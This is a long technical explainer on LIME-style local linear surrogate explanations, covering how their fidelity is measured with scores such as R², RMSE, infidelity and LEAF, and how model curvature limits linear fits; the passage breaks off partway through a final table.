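# Local fidelity and the limits of linear surrogate explanations

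## What a local linear surrogate is and what it promises

A local linear surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. Hospitals, lenders and courts use machine-learning models with too many parameters for anyone to read the reason for a decision from them, and some vendors keep the parameters secret. Surrogate methods treat such a model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They submit many altered copies of one input, fit a weighted sum to the outputs, and present the weights as an explanation of how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

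The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

The 2016 paper illustrates the idea with a patient. A model predicts that the patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count toward flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction. That decision depends on the list describing the model accurately, which the doctor cannot check by looking at the weights, because they can look the same whether their weighted sum approximates the model closely or hardly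 at all. Local fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely the weighted sum approximates the model near the input.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Let f be the black-box model, x the input and g the surrogate. LIME first describes x in parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or the symptoms in a patient's record. It then takes six steps.

1. It makes perturbations, the altered copies of x. For each one it picks at random how many parts to keep, then which ones, and removes the rest. A string of zeros and ones, the mask, records the choice.
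2. It sends every perturbation to f and stores the output. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of one class.
3. It gives each perturbation a weight that falls with distance from x.
4. It selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large weights pushes many of them to exactly zero.
5. It fits the weights of those K features again by least squares, because Lasso also shrinks the weights that it keeps.
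6. It reports the K weights with their signs.

Behind the steps stands an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is the family of candidate surrogates (here, linear models), and the explanation ξ(x) is the member of G with the smallest total. L measures how badly g misses f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) is a charge for complexity. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss, summed over all perturbations:

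L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a mask and z is the perturbation that the mask produces. The surrogate's output g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the parts that the mask keeps; software versions add a constant. An exponential kernel supplies the proximity weights:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, for instance cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width. A perturbation at distance zero has weight 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at distance σ and 0.018 at 2σ, so an error at 2σ adds almost nothing to the surrogate's loss. Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero weights and infinite for any other, which makes K a hard cap. Finding the best K features is intractable, so LIME uses Lasso instead and may choose a set that is not quite the best.

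Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a deep decision tree that flags spam among YouTube comments as its black box. The tree rates the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam with probability 0.99. The chapter shows five perturbations of this comment. The two that keep "channel!" still score 0.99, and the three that drop it score 0.17. A surrogate with a constant of 0.17 and a single weight of 0.82 on "channel!" therefore reproduces all five outputs, and the chapter's own fit also gives "channel!" the only nonzero weight it lists. However, seven tokens allow 128 masks, and the tree could behave differently on those not shown.

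The Python *lime package*, the software that most people run, departs from the paper in places. According to its documentation, it fits the weights by ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, and offers Lasso only as one option for choosing features. The change of regression matters little, since Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that with the default 5,000 perturbations the penalty is too small to make the result visibly different from ordinary least squares.

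### Masks, bins and continuous perturbations

Masks suit text and images well. In text, a mask keeps or removes each word. In images, LIME groups neighboring pixels of similar color into patches called superpixels and grays some of them out, since changing one pixel would rarely change the output. The classifier f may instead take word embeddings (lists of numbers that encode words) or three color values per pixel as input, and the mask connects these inputs to words or patches that a person can understand.

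An applicant's income is neither present nor absent, so perturbing a table can instead mean changing its numbers slightly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME this way, with 200 perturbations per input drawn from a bell curve and a kernel width of 0.1. It also ran Kernel SHAP, a related method that fits a similar regression to masks. Kernel SHAP chooses its weights to approximate Shapley values, which divide credit according to a rule from game theory.

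By default, the Python package instead cuts each numerical feature into quartiles and records only whether a perturbation falls in the same quartile as the input. For a loan applicant whose income is in the third quartile, income becomes the yes-or-no feature "income in the third quartile". As Garreau and von Luxburg describe it, the package draws a quartile at random for every feature, draws a value inside it, sends the resulting row to f, and fits the surrogate to the yes-or-no features. They prove that the explanation depends only on which quartiles the input's features fall in, so two applicants who share a quartile on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if f scores them differently.

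The word "local" is used loosely here as well. The documentation gives a default kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. In the package's version of the kernel, which has an extra 2 in the denominator, a perturbation that falls outside the applicant's quartile on every feature still has a weight of about 0.41. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) observed that these samples resemble a global neighborhood more than a local one, with only the weighting to offset this.

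So the weights mean different things in different setups:

| Perturbation | What a weight stands for |
|---|---|
| Mask over words or patches | Typical change in f's output when the part is present instead of removed |
| Quartile bins | With a very wide kernel, f's average output inside the input's quartile minus its average outside |
| Small continuous changes | Slope: change in f's output per unit of the feature |

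Linear surrogates are attractive because they promise a simple approximation of a complex model. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations*, a documentation page for the widely used toolkit InterpretML, says that with a narrow enough focus, even simple linear models can approximate a black box well. The idea comes from calculus, where any smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification. It holds for small continuous changes to a smooth f, but gives no assurance for masks, because the smallest possible change to a mask already affects a whole word or patch. Whether a weighted sum fits there must be checked for each input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that such weights have meaning only relative to choices like the perturbation distribution, and they ask authors to report those choices.

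### Three claims a reader may take from the weights

Suppose a loan officer reads that a recent default has a weight of −0.30 and a high income a weight of +0.12. The officer might conclude any of the following:

- Prediction: for applications similar to this one, adding up the weights gives roughly the score that the black box would give.
- Response: if the default were absent and all else stayed the same, the black box's score would rise by about 0.30.
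- Computation: inside the black box, the default record counts for more than income.

Local fidelity concerns prediction. The other two claims need further support, and they can fail while the surrogate's outputs match well.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. A model that predicts rearrest may use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a surrogate fitted to real defendants could match the model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. The surrogate would then misstate which inputs the model uses. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. The news organization fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

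LIME's default sampling partly protects against that error. It draws features independently, which breaks the correlations, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature f ignores then gets a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. They also prove that for a linear f the weights are proportional to f's own coefficients, so in that case the claim about response is sound. But independent draws also produce unlikely combinations of values, as the *LIME* chapter points out, and the surrogate is fitted to f's behavior on those too.

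No sampling scheme can support the claim that the surrogate describes how f computes its outputs, because LIME uses only those outputs. If a neural network and a lookup table return the same output for every perturbation, LIME gives them the same explanation, even when the surrogate fits perfectly.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from language models, though it uses whole models as surrogates for one another, not linear fits. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The study compared how strongly each model favored an answer and how much that preference shifted when one sentence at a time was deleted. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. Some of the gap reflects agreement on which answer is right, and the gap can reverse when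 both models answer correctly. LIME is less exposed to this problem because it fits its surrogate to the deletions themselves. Still, checking a surrogate only on intact inputs reveals little about how the black box responds to changes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, recommends a separate test that explains both the surrogate and the black box and compares their highest-ranked features.

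Published work often moves from the claim that a surrogate predicts a model's outputs near an input to the claim that it describes how the model computes them. For example, *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a variant of LIME, requires the surrogate to capture the black box's behavior close to the input and infers that the explanation then represents the model's decision-making process. Nothing in the fitting procedure supports that inference. Rudin proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

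The weights describe f rather than the world it was trained on. For example, the list of symptoms describes a model of influenza, though the doctor may care about influenza itself. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real quantity less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

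### The limits that LIME's authors foresaw

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear surrogate may not exist. They also noted that masks of present and absent patches cannot explain some models. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole picture, which such masks cannot express.

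As a remedy, they proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. They suggested that the same estimate could help choose between linear surrogates and other kinds, but left that for later work because linear explanations had done well in their experiments. In those experiments, LIME recovered over 90 percent of the features used by interpretable test models.

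A few months later, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by the same authors, was more cautious. It pointed out that even when an explanation is locally faithful, a user cannot easily tell how far the local region extends, or where inside it the linear fit is better or worse. Its example was a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The explanation's weights helped explain one person's prediction but left it unclear whether the same reasoning applied to anyone else.

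The Python and R packages implement the idea of showing users the fit. The Python package returns the surrogate's R², which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of f's outputs, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which users can compare with f's. According to the change log of *lime 0.5.4*, the R version that Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2026) released in October 2026, every plot now displays the fit so that users can judge the explanation's quality. In the 2016 proposal, LIME estimates faithfulness from the same perturbations it uses to fit the weights.

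## How local fidelity is measured

LIME's software reports R², but researchers use many other scores under the names fidelity and faithfulness, and two scores can rank the same pair of surrogates in opposite order. A small example shows how. Let the black box be f(x) = x² and the input x = 1. The surrogate is g(x) = 2x − 1, the tangent, which touches the curve at the input and has the same slope there. Five points stand in for the neighborhood:

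| Point z | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = z² | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1.5625 | 2.25 |
| g(z) = 2z − 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Error f(z) − g(z) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

LIME would fit a line to these five points by least squares, which gives 2x − 0.875. This line has the same slope as the tangent but lies 0.125 higher, because the curve rises above the tangent on both sides.

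### Comparing the outputs of f and g

The error at the input, |f(x) − g(x)|, is the easiest score to compute. It is 0 for the tangent and 0.125 for the least-squares line. A large error means the surrogate misses the prediction it should explain. But a small error is weak evidence of local fidelity, because infinitely many lines match f at a single point, including the constant g(x) = 1, which ignores x.

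*There once was a package called lime*, the introduction to the R package, describes a classifier that assigns five iris flowers to the species setosa with probability 1. The surrogates return between 0.97 and 0.99 for the same flowers, but their R² is only 0.67 to 0.70. In other cases, a surrogate disagrees with f about the input's own label. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, then suggests a smaller kernel width, but warns that the two predictions can still differ if the input is an outlier or lies near a decision boundary.

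Root mean square error (RMSE) covers the whole neighborhood:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² )

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is 0.16 for the tangent and 0.10 for the least-squares line. RMSE is in the units of f's output, so a reader who knows those units can judge whether the error matters. An error of 0.16 is large for a probability but trivial for a house price in dollars. For the same reason, RMSE cannot be used to compare surrogates of models with different kinds of output. Squaring also gives the largest errors most of the influence. For the tangent, the two outermost points contribute 94 percent of the total squared error.

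R² removes the units by dividing by the variation in f. In its weighted form, each perturbation counts according to its proximity weight πₓ:

R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ πₓ(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of f's outputs. With equal weights, the tangent scores 1 − 0.133/2.555, or about 0.95, and the least-squares line scores 0.98. A kernel width of 0.25 reduces the weight of the outermost points to 0.018, and the tangent then scores higher, with 0.98 against 0.91 for the least-squares line.

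The division can make R² misleading where f barely varies. Suppose the input is x = 0 instead of 1, with five points spaced as before. The tangent there is g(x) = 0, and its errors are the same as in the table, so RMSE is still 0.16. But f now ranges only from 0 to 0.25, and R² drops from 0.95 to −1.43. Even the best line, the constant 0.125, has an R² of 0, although it is never off by more than 0.125. This often happens with classifiers. If f returns between 0.98 and 0.99 for every perturbation, a surrogate can be within 0.01 everywhere and still have an R² of 0. Conversely, R² can be high despite large errors where f varies a great deal, so it should be reported with RMSE.

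Label agreement is the share of perturbations for which f and g fall on the same side of a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, f is above it at all five points, but the tangent is below it at z = 0.5, so agreement is 80 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.3 increases agreement to 100 percent, although f and g haven't changed. The score counts only errors that put f and g on opposite sides of the threshold, regardless of their size. It is least informative when nearly all perturbations share a label. At a threshold of 0.2, a constant surrogate of 1 would agree with f at all five points and score higher than the tangent.

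| Score | Tangent 2x − 1 | Least-squares line 2x − 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the input | 0 | 0.125 |
| RMSE | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| R², equal weights | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| R², kernel width 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Label agreement, threshold 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

### Which perturbations to score on

LIME's packages compute the R² they display on the same perturbations used to fit the surrogate's weights, which makes the surrogate look more accurate than it is. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest error on those samples, so part of the match is specific to them. In an extreme case, a line fitted to only two points of the curve, x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, is 2x − 0.75. It passes through both points, so its R² is 1, but its R² on the other three points is 0.74.

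A least-squares surrogate's R² on the samples it was fitted to overstates its fidelity more as the number of features grows. If the outputs of n perturbations were unrelated to the p features, this R² would still average p/(n − 1). The tables in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* have about 93 features on average. With that many features and 200 perturbations, R² would average 0.47 even if the outputs were unrelated to the features. With ten features and 5,000 perturbations, it would average only 0.002, but a narrow kernel can bring the problem back because only the few perturbations close to the input then carry much weight.

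The displayed R² also cannot fall below 0. A surrogate that sets every weight to zero and predicts the average scores 0 on the fitting samples, and a least-squares fit cannot score lower. The software therefore never shows users the negative scores that indicate a surrogate is worse than a constant.

Held-out scoring avoids both problems. The user draws new perturbations from the same neighborhood, queries f on them and uses the results to compute the score. The only drawback is the extra queries.

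Fresh samples do not make up for a badly chosen neighborhood, however. The *LIME* page in the documentation of eli5, another Python toolkit with its own version of the method, warns that a high score may only mean that the perturbations are too easy and uniform, or that the kernel gives nearly all of them so little weight that the remaining area is too small to be interesting. In the example, the tangent's R² is 0.998 if the five points span 0.9 to 1.1, and 0.80 if they span 0 to 2, though f and g are the same in both cases. Readers therefore cannot interpret a report of "R² = 0.95" without also knowing the distribution of perturbations, the kernel width and the spread of f's outputs.

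### Checking the weights against changes in f

Many explanation methods return weights but no surrogate output. To score them, researchers change parts of the input and compare f's response with the response that the weights imply. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known score of this kind, infidelity, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

INFD = E[ ( Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

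φ is the list of weights, I is a random change to the input, and x − I is the resulting perturbation. The product Iᵀφ is the change in output that the weights predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

In the example, moving from 1 to 0.5 means I = 0.5. A weight of 2 predicts a drop of 1, but f drops by 0.75, so the squared gap is 0.0625. The average over the five points is 0.027. The tangent and the least-squares line have the same infidelity because they have the same slope, and only the slope enters the formula. In effect, infidelity is the mean squared error of a surrogate that must pass through f's output at the input, so an error in the surrogate's constant does not affect it.

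As with R², the result depends on the choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods minimize infidelity, each for a different distribution of I:

- For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best weights are the gradient, the list of f's slopes at the input.
- For the removal of one feature at a time, they correspond to occlusion scores, which record how much each removal changes the output.
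- For masks drawn with the probabilities that Kernel SHAP uses as weights, they correspond to Shapley values.

The choice of distribution therefore partly determines which method scores best. Infidelity has no upper limit and is measured in squared units of f's output, so its values are not comparable across models. The units of φ must also match those of I. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing weights that measure removals with weights that measure slopes.

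Faithfulness correlation avoids the problem of units. It is the correlation, across random sets of removed features, between the drop in f's output and the sum of the removed features' weights. It lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on scale. In the example, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.99 whether the slope is 2 or 200. The score can therefore support a claim about which features matter more, but not about how far the output would move.

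When researchers know which features f uses, they can check directly whether an explanation includes them. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) defines recall as the share of the truly important features that the explanation includes, and precision as the share of the included features that are truly important. Ribeiro and colleagues reported 90 percent recall for LIME. Neither score accounts for the sizes or signs of the weights, and researchers usually don't know which features a real black box uses.

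### LEAF and its results for LIME and SHAP

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) presented LEAF, a Python toolkit for evaluating linear explanations. The main lesson is that a surrogate can do well on one of LEAF's scores and badly on another. Three of the scores concern fidelity.

LEAF measures local fidelity with the F1 score, a form of label agreement between the model f and the surrogate g, over LIME's own neighborhood. The score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of perturbations that both f and g label positive, FP the number that only g labels positive, and FN the number that only f labels positive. The tangent has four shared positives and one miss, so it scores 8/9, or 0.89.

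Local concordance is the error at the input, turned around so that 1 is perfect:

max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

LEAF computes g(x) from only the K features the user sees. This matters for SHAP, because its weights add up to f's output when all features are included, but not necessarily after the features with smaller weights are dropped.

Prescriptivity tests whether the surrogate can guide someone who wants a different decision. LEAF finds x′, the point nearest to x at which the surrogate reaches the decision threshold y′, and checks f there:

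max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C)

C is the larger of y′ and 1 − y′. In the example, the threshold is 0.2, and the tangent reaches it at x′ = 0.6, where f is still 0.36. Prescriptivity is 1 − 0.16/0.8 = 0.80. Despite this fairly high score, a person who followed the surrogate's advice would receive the same decision as before, because f does not cross the threshold until x falls to about 0.45.

To illustrate the scores, Amparore and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest that uses personality traits to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP 50 times each and kept four of the ten features. LIME's average local fidelity was 0.762 and SHAP's was 0.375. SHAP scored higher on local concordance, with 0.949 compared to LIME's 0.78. It also had higher prescriptivity, meaning its explanation was the better guide to changing the decision despite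 its lower local fidelity.

Part of the gap in local fidelity comes from the test. LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighborhood that LEAF uses for scoring, while SHAP compares the input with background values. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that the score may therefore favor LIME-like methods. They add that a low score can result from either a poor surrogate or a nearby decision boundary too curved for any linear surrogate to match.

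The broader experiments on the caffeine data covered 100 inputs and six types of classifier. LIME reached high local fidelity only for the linear, logistic and random-forest classifiers. Both LIME and SHAP had very poor local fidelity for the neural network and the support vector machine, the two most accurate classifiers. Prescriptivity was also poor for these two. SHAP's advantage in concordance shrank on three other datasets with 15 to 279 features, where its software estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets.

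### Tests of the metrics themselves

When fidelity scores disagree, some of them may be wrong. To check for this, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees, which anyone can read, on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree makes a prediction by checking one pixel after another, so the pixels on its path are exactly the ones it used. They gave each of these pixels a weight based on impurity, a measure of how well a split sorts the training data, and treated the result as a perfect explanation, which a sound metric should give a perfect score.

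None of the four metrics gave a perfect score, which was supposed to be 0 for infidelity and 1 for the others. Besides infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the study tested faithfulness estimate and region perturbation. Faithfulness estimate resembles faithfulness correlation but changes one region at a time. Region perturbation removes regions in order of importance and averages the drop in output.

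| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Infidelity ranged from 0 to 481 across images with black backgrounds alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to perturbations unlike anything in the training data. A patch removed by painting it black blends into a black background but stands out against a textured one. They conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

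That conclusion is too broad for infidelity. The path identifies the right pixels, but impurity weights do not measure how far the output moves when a pixel changes, which is what infidelity tests. A high infidelity score may therefore be correct for those weights. The highest possible region perturbation score depends on how far the output can drop for a given image, so even a flawless explanation may not reach 1. The study provides stronger evidence that the metrics scored the same explanations very differently and that three of the four changed drastically with the background. It did not test R² or RMSE.

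Earlier tests checked whether metrics behave consistently, which does not require a known explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied three such checks to two metrics for image explanations and found both unreliable. Hedström and colleagues examined ten metrics in 2023, and even the best fell short. However, consistency is a weaker standard than correctness, and researchers disagree on which checks a metric must pass.

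Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement is not measurement error at all. They prove that infidelity and two other common scores can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. The other two apply to a set R of features that an explanation selects:

- Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without R). A large drop means that the prediction depends on R.
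- Sufficiency is f(x) − f(R alone). A small drop means that R is enough to support the prediction.

Suppose a spam filter flags any comment that contains "free" or "prize", and a comment contains both. An explanation that selects only "free" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone triggers the filter. Its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result for this comment, because the filter still flags the comment when "free" is removed. Both scores are accurate, but they test different claims, and a list of features doesn't make clear which claim it supports.

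Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: what the explanation claims about f, which perturbations test the claim, and how to combine the results. They recommend making these choices according to the explanation's purpose. That suggests RMSE or R² on fresh perturbations of realistic applications for a loan officer who wants to predict the scores of similar applications. Prescriptivity better suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. However, unnatural perturbations can still distort a score that suits its purpose.

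### Scores in studies from 2026

Current studies still mix these measures. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* uses two of the nine faithfulness metrics in the Quantus toolkit, faithfulness estimate and selectivity, the second of which is related to region perturbation. Quantus implements selectivity for images, so the researchers had to reshape each table row as if its features were pixels. Both metrics test the weights, but neither checks whether a surrogate's outputs match f.

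Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compare outputs using unweighted R². For a neural network with four hidden layers, standard linear LIME's average R² ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on diabetes progression, and it exceeded 0.6 on only two of eight datasets. But repeated runs gave almost identical weights, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 on every dataset, so stable weights are not evidence of a good fit. The study also reports that linear LIME's R² often falls below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with its main results, where the average R² for the four-layer network is never that low.

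On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, the same study gives linear LIME an R² of 0.30. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also used a dataset called California Housing, and LIME failed the paper's pass-or-fail faithfulness test in only 6 percent of cases. The two studies used different black boxes and tests, so their results are compatible, but they would give readers very different impressions of LIME. The choice of score also matters within the second study. On wine quality data, LIME passed the test in 80 percent of cases, but its rank-based faithfulness score was only 0.31 on a scale where random weights score about 0.

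The meaning of "fidelity" can change even within a single paper. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained neural networks to detect faults in a power system from currents and voltages, and to predict the energy use of buildings. For LIME, they define fidelity as weighted R² over the perturbations, averaged across test cases. They report, without giving numbers, that LIME worked well for fault detection, where they describe the decision boundary as close to linear, and poorly for energy use, which depends on building type in a very non-linear way.

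Yet the paper's fidelity scores for SHAP are 1.00 for fault detection and 0.998 for energy use. They measure whether the constant and the weights add up to f's output at each input, with the errors converted into an R² across many inputs. Kernel SHAP is designed to make them add up, so a score near 1 is almost automatic and does not show how well a weighted sum matches the energy model around any particular building. LIME's R² does measure that match, and the result was poor. The framework of Nanduri and colleagues includes fidelity scores, as a sign of reliability, in the information it sends to a language model, which then writes an explanation for people without technical training.

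## What a linear fit loses when the model curves

Nanduri and colleagues put LIME's poor fit for energy use down to non-linearity. For a smooth model, a short calculation shows how much fit a given amount of non-linearity costs. Near the input x, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates f:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + v·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change that a perturbation makes to x, v is the gradient of f at x, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The diagonal entries of H measure how fast the slope for a feature changes as that feature changes, and the other entries measure how fast it changes as a different feature changes. A linear surrogate can reproduce the first two terms but not the third because, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note, its Hessian is zero everywhere.

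### How curvature lowers R²

Suppose that f is exactly quadratic and that each perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. Evenly spread perturbations weighted by the Python package's kernel give the same neighborhood. The least-squares linear fit then follows in four steps.

1. The quadratic term has the same value at δ and −δ, so it is uncorrelated with every feature. The fitted slopes are therefore exactly v, whatever the width.
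2. The surrogate's constant absorbs the average of the quadratic term, which is ½σ² times the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). The fitted value at the input is off by this amount.
3. The rest of the quadratic term is error. If the axes are rotated to make H diagonal, with entries λᵢ, the term becomes ½Σλᵢδᵢ². Each δᵢ² has variance 2σ⁴, so the error has variance ½σ⁴‖H‖², where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H.
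4. The linear term v·δ has variance σ²|v|².

R² is the linear term's share of the total variance:

R² = |v|² / (|v|² + ½σ²‖H‖²)

For a given σ, R² depends on the model's curvature relative to its slope. To keep R² above 0.9, σ must stay below about 0.47·|v|/‖H‖. More perturbations cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the surrogate's linearity rather than from the sampling. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define a similar limit for any class of surrogates, as the smallest error the class can achieve in a given neighborhood.

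Step 2 also explains why the least-squares line in the earlier example of f(x) = x² lay 0.125 above the tangent. The second derivative is 2 and the five points have a variance of 0.125, so the offset is ½ · 2 · 0.125. But a small offset does not imply a good fit, because upward curvature in one direction and downward curvature in another cancel in the trace, while both add to ‖H‖².

The calculation does not apply to LIME's default quartile bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that with bins the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even when f is linear. Extending its analysis to curved models requires a bound on the Hessian near the input and a kernel that is not too wide.

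### A product of two features

The function f = x₁x₂ is a simple example of how the R² of a linear fit depends on the position of the input. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁). Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so ‖H‖² is 2 and the trace is 0 at every input. At (1, 1), R² is 2/(2 + σ²).

| Input | R² at σ = 0.1 | R² at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.02 |
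| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so R² is 0 at every neighborhood width. The surrogate gives both features a weight of zero, although together they determine the output completely. It also matches f exactly at the input, so checking that one prediction would not reveal the problem.

The root mean squared error is σ² at all three inputs. A narrower neighborhood reduces the absolute error, but at (0, 0) the variation in f shrinks just as fast. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) give this as a reason not to shrink the neighborhood to nothing, since the surrogate would match f at the input but might consist of little more than a constant.

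Noise in the black box sets another lower limit on the width. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, ask a language model to classify a text and to list the factors behind its answer, with a weight for each. They then change the weights slightly, ask for new probabilities, and fit a linear surrogate from weights to probabilities. They estimate H by adding quadratic terms to the regression, and approximate the surrogate's mean squared error at radius r as

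‖H‖²r⁴/36 + s²/(n·rᵈ)

where s² is the variance of the noise, n the number of perturbations and d the number of factors. Curvature dominates at a large radius and noise at a small one. With the five factors that Chen and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in ‖H‖ reduces the best radius only to about 60 percent of its former value. They discard perturbations beyond the estimated best radius.

When f is more complicated than a quadratic, the fitted slopes also depend on the width. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) cite a proof that a linear fit under bell-curve noise converges to the average of f's gradients over the neighborhood. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function can achieve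 over all inputs. The proof picks a point where the explanation fails and builds a neighborhood that includes it. That point may be far from the input, so the theorem limits how far an explanation can be extended but not how well it can fit nearby.

### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks have no curvature of this kind in their logits, the raw class scores. Their units compute the ReLU function, max(0, u), so each logit is linear within each of many input regions. Inside a region, the Hessian is zero and a linear surrogate is exact. The surrogate fails when perturbations cross into another region, and this cannot be predicted from the Hessian at the input.

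A single unit, f(x) = max(0, x), shows the effect. Its slope changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0. For an input at x = 0, R² is 0.73 at every width. It is 0.94 for an input one σ above 0 and 0.37 for an input one σ below. The gradient at the lower input is zero, so a tangent there would give the feature no influence, while a fitted line gives it a small positive slope.

Converting logits into probabilities adds smooth curvature. If a two-class network's logit has slope w, the curvature of the probability p divided by its slope is |1 − 2p|·|w|. This ratio is zero at p = 0.5 and close to |w| at p = 0.99. By the R² formula, a linear surrogate fitted to a confident probability therefore fits relatively badly even where the logit is linear. Fitting the surrogate to the logit avoids this problem.

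Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, tested whether accounting for the curvature of the loss, the penalty that training minimizes, changes an explanation. They derived an exact formula for the Hessian, which describes this curvature, in ReLU networks. They then compared two versions of their method, one that ranks pixels by the gradient alone and one that adds the Hessian term. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the two versions nearly agreed when the network was confident and differed considerably when it was not.

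Singla and colleagues proved that at high confidence and with many classes, the Hessian acts almost entirely along the gradient, so adding it leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. Even at high confidence, the curvature can still be large compared with the slope. In the two-class case, the ratio of curvature to slope for the loss is p·|w|, which rises with confidence.

### Curvature measured near real inputs

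Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured almost the same ratio as the one in the R² formula. Their normalized curvature uses the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue, which is never greater than ‖H‖, in place of ‖H‖ and divides it by the size of the gradient. They averaged it over test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for an 18-layer network trained in several ways.

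| Training | Normalized curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% |
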